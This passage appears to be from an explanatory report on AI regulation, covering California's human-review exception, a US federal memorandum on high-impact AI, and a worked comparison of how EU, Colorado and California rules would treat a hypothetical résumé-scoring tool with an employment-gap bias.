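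These duties apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency narrowed them after businesses objected.

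The exception requires real human review, not rubber-stamping. But even conscientious reviewers can miss a consistent bias, as many participants did in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and their colleagues. A business whose recruiters missed such a bias might sincerely believe it was exempt. The state's separate civil-rights regulations would still cover its tool, but they don't require a risk assessment.

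### Federal agencies in the United States

The US government holds its own agencies to a stricter standard than Colorado or California sets for businesses. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects its expected use. It must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

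The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and required them to stop using high-impact systems that didn't comply. It lets an agency's chief AI officer grant waivers, and exempts some small pilot programs. The new deadline of April 2026 was 16 months later than the one in the Biden administration's version, which was December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year.

Compliance is hard for outsiders to judge because each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, tests them itself and reports them in its own inventory. Most of the inventories that federal auditors checked in 2023 had errors or gaps, and even an accurate inventory could list few high-impact systems only because the agency applied that label narrowly. The rules also don't cover state systems, such as Michigan's fraud system and Arkansas's home-care formula.

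### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a vendor launches a new tool in January 2028 that scores résumés from 0 to 100. A large retailer has 1,000 applicants for 50 interviews. Its recruiter opens the 50 résumés with the highest scores and rejects the other 950 applicants without reading theirs. The table assumes that the current dates hold.

| | EU | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
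| Is the tool covered? | Yes, as a high-risk system | Yes, because its scores affect the outcome | Yes, because nobody reviews the 950 rejections |
| Vendor, before sale | Test, document, certify and register the tool | Describe its uses, data and known limits | Supply facts for the retailer's risk assessment |
| Retailer, before use | Assign trained oversight; inform workers and their representatives | Post a notice | Complete a risk assessment; give notice; prepare an opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
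| Test on the retailer's own past applicants | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Approval by an outside body | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Rejected applicant | Explanation on request | Explanation within 30 days; can request correction and human review | Explanation on request; any appeal the retailer offers |

Suppose the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which puts parents and people who have been ill at a disadvantage. Of the three, only the EU requires the vendor to check for such a fault before selling the tool. The vendor would also decide whether any fault it found was serious enough to fix. If it had sold its first copy two months earlier, the Act would not require the check.

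In Colorado, the retailer could start using the tool as soon as it had posted a notice. It would then owe explanations to all 950 rejected applicants. If 10% of them asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, the recruiter would need about 32 hours. A woman whose résumé showed a gap by mistake could have the dates corrected. If the gap was real, she would have nothing to correct, and the law wouldn't entitle her to a new score. Her best hope would be that a human reviewer saw the gap had nothing to do with the job.

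In California, the risk assessment might lead the retailer to ask the vendor how the tool treats gaps. The retailer could also avoid the rules by having trained recruiters read every application with its score and letting them disregard the score. Reading 1,000 applications at three minutes each would take 50 hours. A careful recruiter might save some applicants with gaps from rejection, but if most of the recruiters trusted the scores, the fault would remain and the retailer would have no duty under these rules to look for it.
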